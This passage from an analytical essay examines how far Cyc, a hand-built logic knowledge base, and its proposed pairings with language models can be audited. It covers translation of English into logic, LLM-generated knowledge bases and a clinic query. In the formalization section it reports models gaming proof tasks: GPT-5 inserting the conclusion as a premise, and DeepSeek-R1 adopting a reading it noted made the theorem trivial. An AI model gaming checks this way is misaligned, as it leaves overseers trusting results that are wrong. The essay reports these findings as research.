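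Lenat could fairly say that this did no harm to anyone checking an answer, because a program that never returned a result never put a false step in a trace. But for decades the team believed that Cyc had a fallback, when in practice the specialised modules did all the reasoning. Anyone who relied on the documented design would have overestimated what Cyc could prove, and so read too much into its failure to find an argument.

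Engineers can rerun a list of old questions after each change to see which answers differ, instead of trying to predict the effects. This is ordinary practice in software, and Cyc's traces would help explain each difference. This method does not detect changes in answers to questions that are not on the list.

### Surveying the whole knowledge base

Someone who wants to survey Cyc has to understand its microtheories, or contexts, because an assertion holds only in its own microtheory and in the more specific ones that inherit from it. *Obituary for Cyc* reports more than 20,000 microtheories in 2010, some of them 50 levels below the most general one, BaseKB. Lenat and Marcus gave a figure about half as large for 2023 and said that Cyc keeps the number down by building some microtheories on demand, for instance by combining two existing ones. The two figures may also count different things.

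Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010), whom Liu quotes, studied the hierarchy in ResearchCyc, a version that Cycorp licensed to researchers. They found it "difficult, manual, and error prone" to work out how the microtheories were arranged. General information about clothing, for example, sat in a microtheory that inherited from one about manufactured things. That microtheory inherited from one of vocabulary about manufactured things, which inherited from BaseKB. But every microtheory in ResearchCyc also had a direct link to BaseKB, so the links didn't show which microtheories were closely related. Choosing the right microtheory for a new assertion could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes.

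Lenat (1995) wrote that people would need tools for browsing knowledge bases as large as Cyc's, and that without better tools, application developers would have to spend months learning how Cyc worked internally.

Nobody is likely to survey Cyc by reading it. At one minute each, its 24.5 million assertions would take about 408,000 hours to read, or 204 person-years of 2,000 hours, so a team of 20 would need about ten years. If Cyc kept doubling every six years, as Liu estimates it has done, it would be about three times as large by the time they finished. One minute is optimistic, because it leaves no time to look up definitions or check the microtheory. Reading assertions one at a time would also miss errors like the melted statue, which arise from combinations of assertions, and 24.5 million assertions form about 300 trillion pairs.

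An auditor could read a random sample instead. If 300 randomly chosen assertions contained no errors, the auditor could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all assertions were wrong. Reading them would take five hours at a minute each. This is the most practical way to judge Cyc's overall quality, and it is an advantage of storing knowledge in separate statements. But 1 per cent of Cyc is 245,000 assertions, and the sample wouldn't show which assertions were false.

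Asking questions is another way to survey a knowledge base, and it also reveals gaps. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc team in 1994 with a list of prepared questions, but never got to ask them. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, an account on a University of New Mexico website, he found Cyc very impressive as an experiment, but somewhat unstable and able to perform only within a narrow range. A mailing-list post about the visit, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, put Cyc's coverage at less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect. By the time of the post, Cyc had grown about threefold, to 1.4 million assertions, but its writer doubted that this would have made much difference.

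Both accounts are second-hand and describe a system perhaps a fiftieth of Cyc's later size, so they are a poor guide to what Cyc contains now. They do suggest that even an expert visitor found it hard to learn what Cyc contained. The Halo exam was unusual because Vulcan gave the teams time to translate every question.

### Where the defenders' replies succeed

Lenat and Marcus could answer the worry about size by saying that people check every assertion by hand. By their account, ontologists ask whether each assertion is true by default, whether it is general enough and which microtheories it belongs in. If so, at least one trained person has looked at every statement in Cyc, which nobody can say about the training text of a language model.

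The cost figures in *Obituary for Cyc* make it hard to believe that these checks were always thorough. Liu estimates that a person-year of work on Cyc cost about $100,000, or $50 an hour. At that rate, the $5 that an assertion cost until 2010 paid for six minutes of labour, and the 70 cents it cost after 2015 paid for 50 seconds. That time had to cover finding and writing the assertion as well as checking it. Around 1990, Lenat's team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including testing. Liu's figures are rough because he pieced them together from scattered public statements, and many later assertions may be simple facts that staff could approve in batches. Even so, 50 seconds is much less than the several minutes that Conesa and colleagues give for choosing a microtheory. Cycorp also did these checks itself, so they cannot replace an outside audit.

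A second safeguard is a tool that shows ontologists any existing knowledge that appears to contradict an assertion they enter. Lenat and Marcus say this is usually useful because it prompts the ontologist to work out the context in which each statement holds. This is an advantage over a collection of documents, where two incompatible claims can remain for years. But the tool catches only conflicts with what is already in Cyc. It could not have caught the conclusion about the melted statue, because Cyc had no statement about the shape of statues that contradicted it.

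The most convincing reply is that an auditor does not have to understand all of Cyc. A patient who questions a diagnosis needs to check only the argument for that diagnosis, not the rest of Cyc's 24 million assertions. The auditor also doesn't need to know how the modules work. If a module balances a chemical equation, anyone can check the result by counting the atoms on each side. This reply succeeds for answers that rest on a moderate number of stated premises. An auditor who finds a false premise has a reason to reject the argument, even if they can't predict what Cyc will answer next.

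The reply is weaker when the answer depends on Cyc having failed to find something. An answer such as "no known reason against this treatment" rests entirely on the search, so the auditor has no counterargument to check. The auditor instead needs to know what the knowledge base covers and how thoroughly Cyc searched, and both are difficult to find out. Long arguments also take time to check. At one minute per step, one of Cyc's hundred-step arguments takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is reasonable for research on a gene or a major decision about surgery, but few people would spend that long on a chatbot's answer.

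### What outsiders can examine now

All these checks require the auditor to see the argument and look up its terms. After the Halo pilot, Vulcan put all three systems online with the scores for each question, so anyone could rerun the exam. Cyc has since become much less open.

Cycorp published its last version of OpenCyc in 2012. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, explaining that people had been mistaking the fragment for the whole of Cyc. ResearchCyc, which contained much more, closed around 2019. According to *Obituary for Cyc*, between 2014 and 2016 Cycorp also took most of its tutorials, vocabulary lists and technical documentation off the web, leaving the documentation available only to commercial customers. Liu thinks the reason was a turn towards commercial work.

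The Internet Archive still has old copies, and Liu has put others online. Outsiders can use them to learn CycL, read the definitions of thousands of concepts and examine the upper levels of Cyc's classification as they stood more than a decade ago. But they can't read the current assertions, inspect the reasoning modules, take a random sample or ask Cyc a question and get a trace.

A customer may be able to do more. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, for instance, were to receive the reasoning behind each suggested patient. But if a company joined Cyc to a public chatbot, the chatbot's users would see only the traces that the company and Cycorp chose to show. A user who read in a trace that Anna is a philosopher could not look up what "philosopher" now means in Cyc.

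## How reliably language models translate English into logic

In most of the proposed pairings, a language model translates the English into logic, a step researchers call formalisation. If the logic does not mean what the English meant, the argument might mislead even someone who could read every assertion in Cyc. These errors are easy to miss because all the reasoning that follows can be correct.

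### GPT-3's attempt at CycL

Lenat and Marcus tried formalisation with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They asked it to put into CycL the question whether "you" touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. Leaving out the lines that contain only "and", GPT-3 wrote:

| GPT-3's CycL | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(thereExists ?object` | There is an object |
| `(isa ?object BlueObject)` | It is a blue object |
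| `(located ?object (CityFn ParisFrance))` | It is in Paris |
| `(thereExists ?date` | There is a date |
| `(isa ?date Date)` | It is a date |
| `(dayOfDate ?date 25)` | Its day is 25 |
| `(monthOfDate ?date 9)` | Its month is September |
| `(yearOfDate ?date 2022)` | Its year is 2022 |
| `(touched ?object ?date)` | The date touched the object |

Much of GPT-3's translation is sensible. A yes-or-no question can become a statement for Cyc to prove, and GPT-3 introduced an object and a date and then listed conditions on each. The worst mistake is the last line, which Lenat and Marcus read as saying that the date did the touching. GPT-3 left out "you", so nothing else in the formula could have done it. Lenat and Marcus also say that several relation names are wrong, and that some relations have the wrong number or type of arguments (the things that a relation connects).

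The third line has a subtler problem. Where the question mentions the capital of France, GPT-3 correctly wrote "Paris", but it made that inference itself, so Cyc's trace would not show it. An auditor would want to see that step if the question had been about Bolivia, whose constitution names Sucre as the capital although the government sits in La Paz.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Software can catch some of these faults. A parser, which checks text against the grammar of a language, rejects a formula with a missing bracket. A program that has Cyc's vocabulary can also reject relation names that don't exist and relations with too many arguments. If the definition of `touched` requires a physical object to do the touching, the program can reject the date. It can then send the model an error message and prompt it to try again.

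Other formulas pass all these checks and still mean the wrong thing. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" need "there is" and "for every" in opposite orders. If a translator swaps the order, both formulas are still valid logic:

- **Mother:** ∃*x* ∀*y* mother(*x*, *y*) now means that one woman is the mother of every Swede. This is false, and Cyc could discover that from any two Swedes it knows to have different mothers.
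- **King:** ∀*y* ∃*x* king(*x*, *y*) now means that each Swede has some king, possibly a different one from the next Swede's. This is true, but it is weaker than the English. A program could not use it to conclude that two Swedes have the same king.

The second error is harder to find, because a true statement doesn't contradict Cyc's knowledge base if everything in the knowledge base is also true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where methods that catch false statements can't show whether a true statement is the one the writer intended.

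Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, classified the ways in which a formula can misrepresent a text. Some of their categories, with simple examples, are:

| Error | The text | The formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | All of Mary's children like football | Some child of Mary's likes football |
| Wrong direction | If it rains, the match is off | If the match is off, it rains |
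| Wrong argument order | Tom taught Anna | Anna taught Tom |
| Wrong predicate | This is a design by Max | Max adores this design |
| Dropped condition | All of Mary's children like football | Everyone likes football |
| Invented premise | (not in the text) | Tom is Mary's child |

The mistake about Max is a real example from DeepSeek-R1, which replaced the designer with an admirer. The AI judge that checked its work did not detect the error.

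A translator can also hide errors by correcting the text. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation of an invalid argument must itself be invalid. This matters for Lenat and Marcus's plan to have Cyc catch a chatbot's false claims. Suppose the chatbot claims that a woman was in both Paris and London at noon. If the translator assumes this is a mistake and writes that she reached London in the evening, Cyc will find no contradiction, and the user will still read the false claim.

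### How often translations are right

Researchers need a correct formula to score a translation against, but most sentences have several. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One formula has a relation between students and the exams they passed. Another has a single property, "passed some exam", which is simpler but can't record which exam. A third gives each student a grade and marks it as sufficient. All three are defensible, and the best choice depends on what the other sentences are about. The survey found no work that directly evaluates a model's choice of vocabulary.

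Many tests check only whether the right conclusions follow from the translated premises, which can hide translation errors. Suppose a model translates "All of Mary's children like football" into a formula meaning "Everyone likes football". The conclusion that her son Tom likes football still follows, so the test counts the translation as correct.

In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), Brunello, Geatti and colleagues instead gave each model a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings. A solver then checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The researchers used 159 sentences from exercises in a university logic course and 1,565 from FOLIO, the puzzle collection also used to test LINC. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 94 per cent correct on the exercises and 80 per cent on FOLIO. The other three models scored 84 or 85 per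 cent on the exercises and 72 to 74 per cent on FOLIO.

Some of the reference formulas were wrong too. The researchers examined 302 FOLIO sentences on which both of the OpenAI models they tested had failed every time, and found errors in 93 of the references. Without those 93 sentences, o3-mini's failure rate would still have been about 15 per cent. If errors were independent, a model with that failure rate would translate a whole five-sentence argument correctly only 44 per cent of the time.

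Some of the difficulty comes from English, where "a" can mean "every" or "some". "A turtle has a shell and can swim" is about turtles in general, but "A child plays with a toy" is about one child. The guidelines for MALLS, a set of 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated, let human checkers accept either reading where a sentence gave no explicit hint. They accepted a formula meaning that at least one turtle has a shell and can swim. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports similar confusion over "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin", and notes that MALLS, part of the training data, contains the same kind of mistake.

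Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted the translations that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed, and those that AI judges accepted as faithful. Reviewers then looked for real errors in the translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges.

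| System | Compiled | Accepted by AI judges | Rejected and found wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

The second row shows why it is risky to judge a translation by whether it compiles. In a separate comparison, giving GPT-5.2 only Lean's error messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. The messages helped the model write valid Lean, but they contained no information about whether the Lean matched the textbook.

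The last column probably understates the errors of the two newest models. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The improvement is still large. GPT-5.2 with tools had confirmed mistranslations for nearly a quarter of the statements, while the reviewers found four in total for the two newest models.

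Everyday reasoning often depends on facts that a text leaves out, so a model may distort the translation to make a proof work. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them. When the models did both in one pass, they mostly reported failure if they could not find a proof. When they answered "true" or "false" in the standard version of the test, they were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

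The researchers then separated translation from proof, finalising the translation before the model began the proof. GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it added the conclusion as a premise. Software can detect added premises by comparing the premises before and after the proof.

DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the translation, where this comparison can't detect them. One problem had a premise about winning at a place and a conclusion about winning at an event. The model wrote that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but used that reading anyway. The argument was missing a rule connecting a place with the events held there, much like the common-sense rules that Cyc's ontologists write.

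Results for general tasks are worse, though they come mostly from older models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none with an error rate below 10 per cent in open-ended areas. In one benchmark for a planning language, GPT-4o got 24.8 per cent of translations right, and the best specially trained model got 34.2 per cent.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for translating English into CycL. Success rates can vary widely between formal languages. *ITPEval* (2026) pooled results from five models and found that about a third of their translations passed basic checks in the proof languages Rocq and HOL Light, compared with 11 per cent in Lean and less than 9 per cent in Isabelle. Models have seen little CycL, since Cycorp has taken most of its documentation offline. A CycL translator must also choose a microtheory and decide whether a rule has exceptions,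 which the tests in ordinary first-order logic don't require.

### Checking a translation

A model can translate a sentence several times, and a solver can check whether the results are equivalent. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes such a check for company policies. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a model may misread the sentence the same way each time and different models tend to share errors. Software can't always determine whether two formulas are equivalent. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, the software proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided.

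*FOL-Proof* (2026) compares a model's formula with readings that a separate program derives from the grammar of the sentence. It certifies the formula if at least one reading is equivalent to it, and it can decline to give a verdict. This check doesn't need a second model to agree with the first. But if the program derives both orders of "there is" and "for every", it will also certify the formula that gives all Swedes the same mother, because grammar allows that reading and only common sense rules it out.

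Models are generally better at translating logic into English than English into logic, so a developer can check a formula by having a model translate it back into English and comparing the result with the original text. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model then translates the new English into logic again, and software tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, another model looks for the faulty step and suggests a repair.

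Suppose a model mistranslates "Every Swede has a mother" into a formula meaning that all Swedes have the same mother. If it then translates the formula back into the original sentence, a reader who sees only the English won't notice the error. When the model translates the English into logic again, a solver comparing the two formulas will find the mismatch if the second is correct, but not if it repeats the error.

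*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation, and compares the two versions clause by clause instead. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a test on a model's Lean statements that people had labelled as faithful or not. The round trip had an F1 score of 0.65, and another automatic method had 0.85. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by matching individual phrases, so a checker can see which part of a statement is wrong. Its benchmark has 460 items with 4,982 matched phrases.

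Human reviewers can miss translation errors too. One of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements says that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On a random sample of another system's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76 to 91 per cent of cases.

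People do better with a question that needs no knowledge of the formal language. nl2spec and ARTEMIS, two systems mentioned in *claimcheck*, show the user partial translations or examples that distinguish one formula from another. In the Swedes example, a system could ask, "Could two Swedes have different mothers?" But the developer has to think of the right question, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that errors persist after such exchanges when a requirement is new or ambiguous.

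These remedies suit a company that translates one policy and then uses the translation thousands of times, since its staff can take the time to examine each rule. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, which needs a new translation for every answer, often within seconds.

### Letting a model write the knowledge base

Lenat and Marcus's plan to have the language model translate its training text into CycL relies on Cyc to repair and check the results. A statement that Cyc can already prove adds nothing new, though the proof suggests that the translation was sound. If Cyc can disprove the statement, then the text, the translation or Cyc may be wrong, or the statement may belong in a different context. If Cyc can do neither, and can't strengthen an existing assertion to cover the statement, the statement is new to Cyc. Such statements are the main reason for the translation, but Cyc's existing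 knowledge can do least to check them. Cyc's repairs could also turn a garbled translation into valid CycL with the wrong meaning, much as Lean's error messages led GPT-5.2 to write valid Lean that misstated the textbook.

The plan also has the model practise by translating Cyc's own English back into CycL. The reference formulas already exist, because Cyc generated the English from them. But Cyc's template English is stilted and more regular than the text the model would later have to translate.

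*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which a language model proposed additions to a hand-built knowledge base. The system, OntoAgent, has about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 word senses, built by hand over three decades. Instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship contained words and meanings that were missing from OntoAgent. Claude 4.5 proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, and all of them passed automatic checks.

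The sentence "Insert the fuse into the holder" implies that a holder is a place or a physical object. The model chose "container" from the existing concepts that fitted and added that a holder is used for holding. For "power panel" it created a new kind of device with a door and circuit breakers as parts. Automatic checks confirmed that each concept existed and that each part was a physical object. When a proposal conflicts with inherited knowledge, as penguins do with the rule that birds fly, the system refers it to a person.

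These checks test whether an entry fits the existing concepts, but an entry can fit and still be misleading. The model filed "fuse" under "circuit breaker" with an added restriction, because the designers prefer a good-enough existing concept to a new one. How well this works depends on the restriction, since people can reset a circuit breaker but have to replace a blown fuse. Nirenburg and colleagues say that they did not measure accuracy at scale, and that they want people to check entries instead of writing them.

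GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases generated by language models, is on a much larger scale. It consists of triples, simple facts that link two things by a relation. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports generating 100 million triples with GPT-4.1 for $14,136. That is about a seventieth of a cent each, roughly 5,000 times cheaper than the 70 cents Liu estimates for a recent Cyc assertion, though triples are much simpler than Cyc's rules. An automatic check of 1,000 triples found 75.5 per cent true and 19.5 per cent false. People who checked 100 found 75 per cent true and 14 per cent false, and could not understand some of the others.

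The next version was smaller and more accurate. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports 38 million triples, with things that share a name more carefully separated. People judged 94.5 per cent of a sample of 200 to be true and 2 per cent false. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that when an AI judge saw the triples without a description of the thing each one was about, the share it called true fell to 80 per cent. A reader who finds such a triple in a trace would need that description too.

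The knowledge bases also show why rules are still useful. In the first GPTKB, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the model listed a parent company in about 61,000 triples, but only 6,000 of these had a matching triple listing the subsidiary. A rule that every company is a subsidiary of its parent would supply the other 55,000. The model's answers also varied. When the researchers asked it about the engineer Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 runs gave about 21 facts each and 32 gave about 38.

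### When nobody can check every assertion

If a language model wrote millions of assertions, Cycorp's staff could not keep checking every one by hand. Lenat and Marcus estimate that the internet contains ten trillion sentences. If a model produced one assertion for every 100,000 sentences, ontologists would have 100 million to check. At a minute each, the checking would take more than 800 person-years, and judging a rule properly takes far longer than a minute.

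Lenat and Marcus could reply that software would check every assertion and people would check samples. Cyc's contradiction tool would become more useful as Cyc's knowledge grew. Ontologists could accept a batch of assertions only if a random sample passed, and examine more from the sources or subjects where they found the most errors. Each assertion could also be stored with the sentence it came from, so that anyone who saw it in a trace could compare the two. The source sentence would be better provenance than an ontologist's name. This would not work for GPTKB, whose triples come from the model's memory rather than from a particular text.

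The reply is reasonable for simple facts, but contradiction checks and sampling have different gaps. A contradiction check would catch the claim that all Swedes have the same mother, but it would miss the weak version about kings and a wrong birthday for someone Cyc had never heard of. Almost every assertion in Cyc allows exceptions, so someone has to decide whether a conflict is an error or a legitimate exception. The more a model writes, the more of these cases people will have to settle.

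A knowledge base can pass a sampling check and still contain many errors. People found 4 false triples among the 200 they checked from GPTKB 2.0. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5 per cent, or 300,000 to 1.9 million false triples. At the sample's rate of 2 per cent, an argument that uses 30 independently drawn triples has only about a 55 per cent chance of containing no false ones.

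Sampling also gives rules and facts equal weight, although a false rule does far more damage. A wrong birthday affects answers about one person, but a wrong rule about parents affects answers about every family. Cycorp could keep checking every rule by hand and sample only the facts. But according to Lenat and Marcus, almost all of Cyc's assertions are general rules, and Cyc can look up most facts elsewhere, so this would save much less labour.

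## What each kind of hybrid lets a person inspect

What a person can check depends on which part of the hybrid produced the answer, even when the language model has translated the English into logic correctly. A record may show that a conclusion follows from certain facts and rules without showing why the system gave it.

### Justification and cause

A justification gives grounds for believing an answer, but those grounds may not be what led the system to give it. Suppose a bank's chatbot turns down a loan application, and the bank then uses Cyc to explain the refusal. Cyc's argument is that the bank lends only to people who earn at least £25,000, and the applicant earns £22,000. This justifies the refusal, and anyone can check it against the bank's policy and the applicant's payslips. But the language model may have refused because of the applicant's postcode, and might have accepted someone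 on the same salary who lived elsewhere. Cyc's argument would not reveal this, because Cyc had no part in the decision.

A patient deciding whether to take a drug mostly needs a justification for the model's answer. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know what caused the answer, and so does an engineer trying to predict whether the model will get the next case right.

When Cyc answers a question by itself, its trace largely shows both the argument for the answer and how Cyc reached it, because the steps in the trace are the ones its programs took. The trace includes every premise the argument used, though it leaves out some influences, such as the time limit on the search. A language model's chain of thought can omit whatever swayed the model. In a hybrid, Cyc's trace shows only how Cyc reached its own conclusions.

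### One clinic query, step by step

The Cleveland Clinic query that MIT Technology Review quoted in 2016, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", shows how much there is to inspect in a short question. In this operation, a surgeon removes a small part of the sac around the heart so that excess fluid can drain (Vidant Health, *Having Pericardial Window Surgery*). The magazine did not print Cyc's reply, but *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers’ Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes the clinic's system and shows it handling similar queries, including one about bloodstream infections within a month of a heart valve replacement. From this account, a reader can follow the query about bacteria from question to reply.

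Before Cyc, a researcher explained a query to a medically trained colleague, who briefed a database specialist. This took about a month on average, according to logs of 900 queries. With Cyc, it usually took 5 to 50 minutes.

The program does not translate the whole question at once. It picks out the terms it knows, such as "pericardial window", and builds small pieces of logic around them, which it shows to the doctor as English phrases with blanks. The doctor highlights the phrases that express what they meant, and Cyc fits them together. In simplified form, with some names made up for illustration, the result might be:

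```
(#$and
   (#$isa ?WINDOW #$PericardialWindowSurgery)
   (#$patientTreated ?WINDOW ?PATIENT)
   (#$isa ?INFECTION #$BloodstreamInfection)
   (#$hasInfection ?PATIENT ?INFECTION)
   (#$after-CCF ?INFECTION ?WINDOW))
```

Using `?PATIENT` twice means that the person who had the operation must be the person with the infection. With two different variables, the program could match one patient's infection with another patient's operation. Cyc often uses common sense to decide whether to reuse a variable. For example, a patient is a person and an operation is an event, so one variable cannot stand for both.

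The doctor can read an English version of the combined query, including the decision to interpret "bacteria" as a bloodstream infection, but can't see everything that went into it. Before showing any phrases, the program discards unlikely meanings of each term, using a filter that its designers first trained on 29 example sentences. It also assumes that "a surgery" and "a valve repair" in the same query are two separate events, although one could be the other. A doctor would have to think of the rejected reading to notice it was missing.

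"After" is the hardest word in the query to interpret. It sets no time limit, but the doctor is unlikely to want patients who caught an infection ten years later. It also leaves open whether the infection must have started after the operation or only have been present then, which matters because an infection sometimes causes fluid to build up around the heart. In *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, a talk to petroleum engineers, Lenat (2018) listed "after" and `startsAfterStartingOf` among 37 relations in time that Cyc distinguishes. The clinic's system had its own version, `after-CCF`, named after the Cleveland Clinic Foundation. A reviewer can see which relation the query uses but needs its definition to know exactly which patients it covers.

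Adding a date creates another ambiguity. "Patients with *x* less than 30 days after *y* in 2009" leaves unclear which event had to happen in 2009. If a surgeon operated on 20 December 2009 and the laboratory found bacteria on 5 January 2010, the patient qualifies only if the year applies to the operation. Lenat and colleagues found that users struggled to keep such conditions straight in English, so the program also draws them on a timeline.

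Once the doctor clicks "Ask", Cyc sends queries to the clinic's databases and combines the results. The databases rarely use the doctor's words. For example, one recorded mild valve regurgitation as `valve_regurg 1+`. Another stored the diameter of the left atrium (one of the heart's chambers) but not whether it was enlarged. Cyc has rules that a left atrium is enlarged if it is wider than 4.2 cm in a man or 3.8 cm in a woman. A cardiologist who disagrees with a limit can find it in the rule and challenge it. The query about bacteria would need a similar rule about which laboratory results count as an infection.

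For an invented patient, the justification might run:

| Step | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient 17 had a pericardial window on 3 March | Operation record |
| 2 | A blood sample from 12 March contained bacteria | Laboratory record |
| 3 | Patient 17 had a bloodstream infection on 12 March | Step 2 and the rule about laboratory results |
| 4 | The infection came after the operation | Steps 1 and 3 |
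| 5 | Patient 17 matches the query | Step 4 and the query |

The reply is a table of patients, and the doctor can click on an answer to read its justification in English. One simple query returned 1,132 answers. Reading all the justifications at a minute each would take about 19 hours, so most doctors would check only a few.

The justifications also cover only the patients whom Cyc found, so there is no row to click on for a patient it wrongly left out. That patient may have gone to another hospital with the infection, or the laboratory may have used a code that Cyc doesn't know. Cyc can store statements about how complete a database is, which helps a little because a reviewer can read and dispute them. Lenat gives the example of telling Cyc that a US Geological Survey database was complete for the populations of American cities.

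Bacteria in a blood sample don't prove that the patient had an infection, because bacteria from the skin can contaminate the sample. Cyc could therefore have arguments both for and against including Patient 17. Lenat gives another example of rival arguments, about whether the Basque separatist group ETA carried out the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. The arguments in favour were that ETA had carried out 75 per cent of terrorist attacks in Spain over 30 years, often struck near elections and had previously hit several targets at once. The arguments against were that nobody had given the warning ETA usually gave before attacks likely to kill many civilians, and that ETA had denied responsibility and was not known to have lied about this before.

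Islamist extremists, not ETA, had carried out the bombings. A reader of the two lists could see that the arguments for ETA's guilt were mostly about its past, while those against were about this attack. Cyc's preference for specific arguments would probably have favoured those against ETA's guilt.

It is less clear whether a reviewer can see why one argument outranks another. In a system for monitoring oil wells, Lenat says, Cyc set out the competing explanations when experts disagreed and named the experts who supported each one. It also learned over time which experts' rules to trust in which circumstances. These learned judgments could change the answer even if the premises stayed the same, so a reviewer would need to see them too.

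In the last step, Cyc's templates produce the wording of the justifications, the column headings and the contents of the table. Lenat and colleagues were surprised to find that a concise, well-formatted reply was one of the biggest influences on whether doctors used the system themselves. They planned to remove whatever the reader already knew from the justifications. This would fix the main complaint about Cyc's explanations in Project Halo, as long as a reviewer could still open the full version.

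### What each design can show

Nobody appears to have published a working version of any of Lenat and Marcus's five pairings, so the first five rows of this table show what a reviewer could see if the builders displayed it. The other rows cover smaller designs that other researchers and companies have built.

| Design | How it read the English | Facts and rules | Inference | Source of the final text | Does the record show what produced the answer? |
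|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc checks a chatbot's claims | The claim in CycL | Those in Cyc's arguments | Cyc's steps | The chatbot | No |
| A chatbot trains on Cyc's conclusions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The chatbot | No |
| A language model drafts assertions for Cyc | Each assertion beside its source sentence, if Cycorp keeps both | All that Cyc used, including the drafts | Cyc's steps | Cyc's templates | Yes |
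| Cyc draws conclusions from a conversation | The conversation in CycL | Statements in the conversation and Cyc's own | Cyc's steps | Cyc's templates or the chatbot | Only for Cyc's conclusions |
| Cyc explains a chatbot's answer | The answer in CycL | Those in Cyc's argument | Cyc's steps | Cyc's templates or the chatbot | No |
| A language model translates a problem for a solver | The formulas | The formulas | The solver's steps, if it prints them | The solver's verdict | Yes, from the formulas onwards |
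| s(CASP) restaurant adviser | The predicates | The program's rules and facts | A justification | The language model | Yes, for the recommendation |
| Amazon's rule checker | The values of the variables | The company's rules | The rules that the answer breaks or satisfies | The chatbot | No |
| Lean proof of a model's result | The formal claim | Definitions and library results | Every step | Whoever writes the paper | No, but the proof stands without it |

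Training a chatbot on Cyc's conclusions gives a reviewer the least to inspect. Cyc might derive the statement "People believe that cats can breathe" and keep a trace of its reasoning. Developers would then add the sentence to billions of others in the training text. Training makes small changes to the model's numerical parameters, and no part of the model stores the sentence with the reasoning behind it. When the chatbot later makes the same claim, it might be drawing on Cyc's sentence, on other text or on a pattern learned from both. Cycorp could still have the trace, but nothing would connect it to the chatbot's answer.

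If an ontologist found a false rule in Cyc, Cyc could withdraw the conclusions that rested on it, but a model trained on those conclusions would still be influenced by them until its developers retrained it. Including the traces in the training text would only teach the model to write text that looks like a trace.

A filter is also limited to checking claims its knowledge covers. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims, and Cyc supports four, contradicts one and lacks the knowledge to check the other five. A display that reported only the contradiction would make the five unchecked claims look as sound as the four that Cyc supports. Users need to see which claims fall into each group.

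The nonexistent journal article that ChatGPT cited to the physician would probably have been among the unchecked claims, because Cyc's common-sense rules don't list medical papers. But if Cyc had an index of the *European Journal of Internal Medicine* and a statement that the index was complete, it could have concluded that the article did not exist. Completeness statements like the one about American cities would make a filter much more useful, although someone has to write each one and keep it accurate.

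Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would eventually take over the rewording of Cyc's traces, but a model that rewords a trace can also change its meaning. Cyc's template might produce "Patient 17 had a bloodstream infection after a pericardial window." A language model asked for more natural wording could write "Patient 17 developed an infection from the operation," which turns the order of events into a claim about cause. A model could also drop the word "usually" from a rule, so that a default seems to have no exceptions. Showing Cyc's version next to the model's would let a careful reader find such changes, though there would be more to read.

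### Sound logic with facts from a language model

In some hybrids, every step is visible but the basic facts still come from a language model. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built one in which a logic program does the reasoning and queries a language model about single facts, such as whether Valium is addictive.

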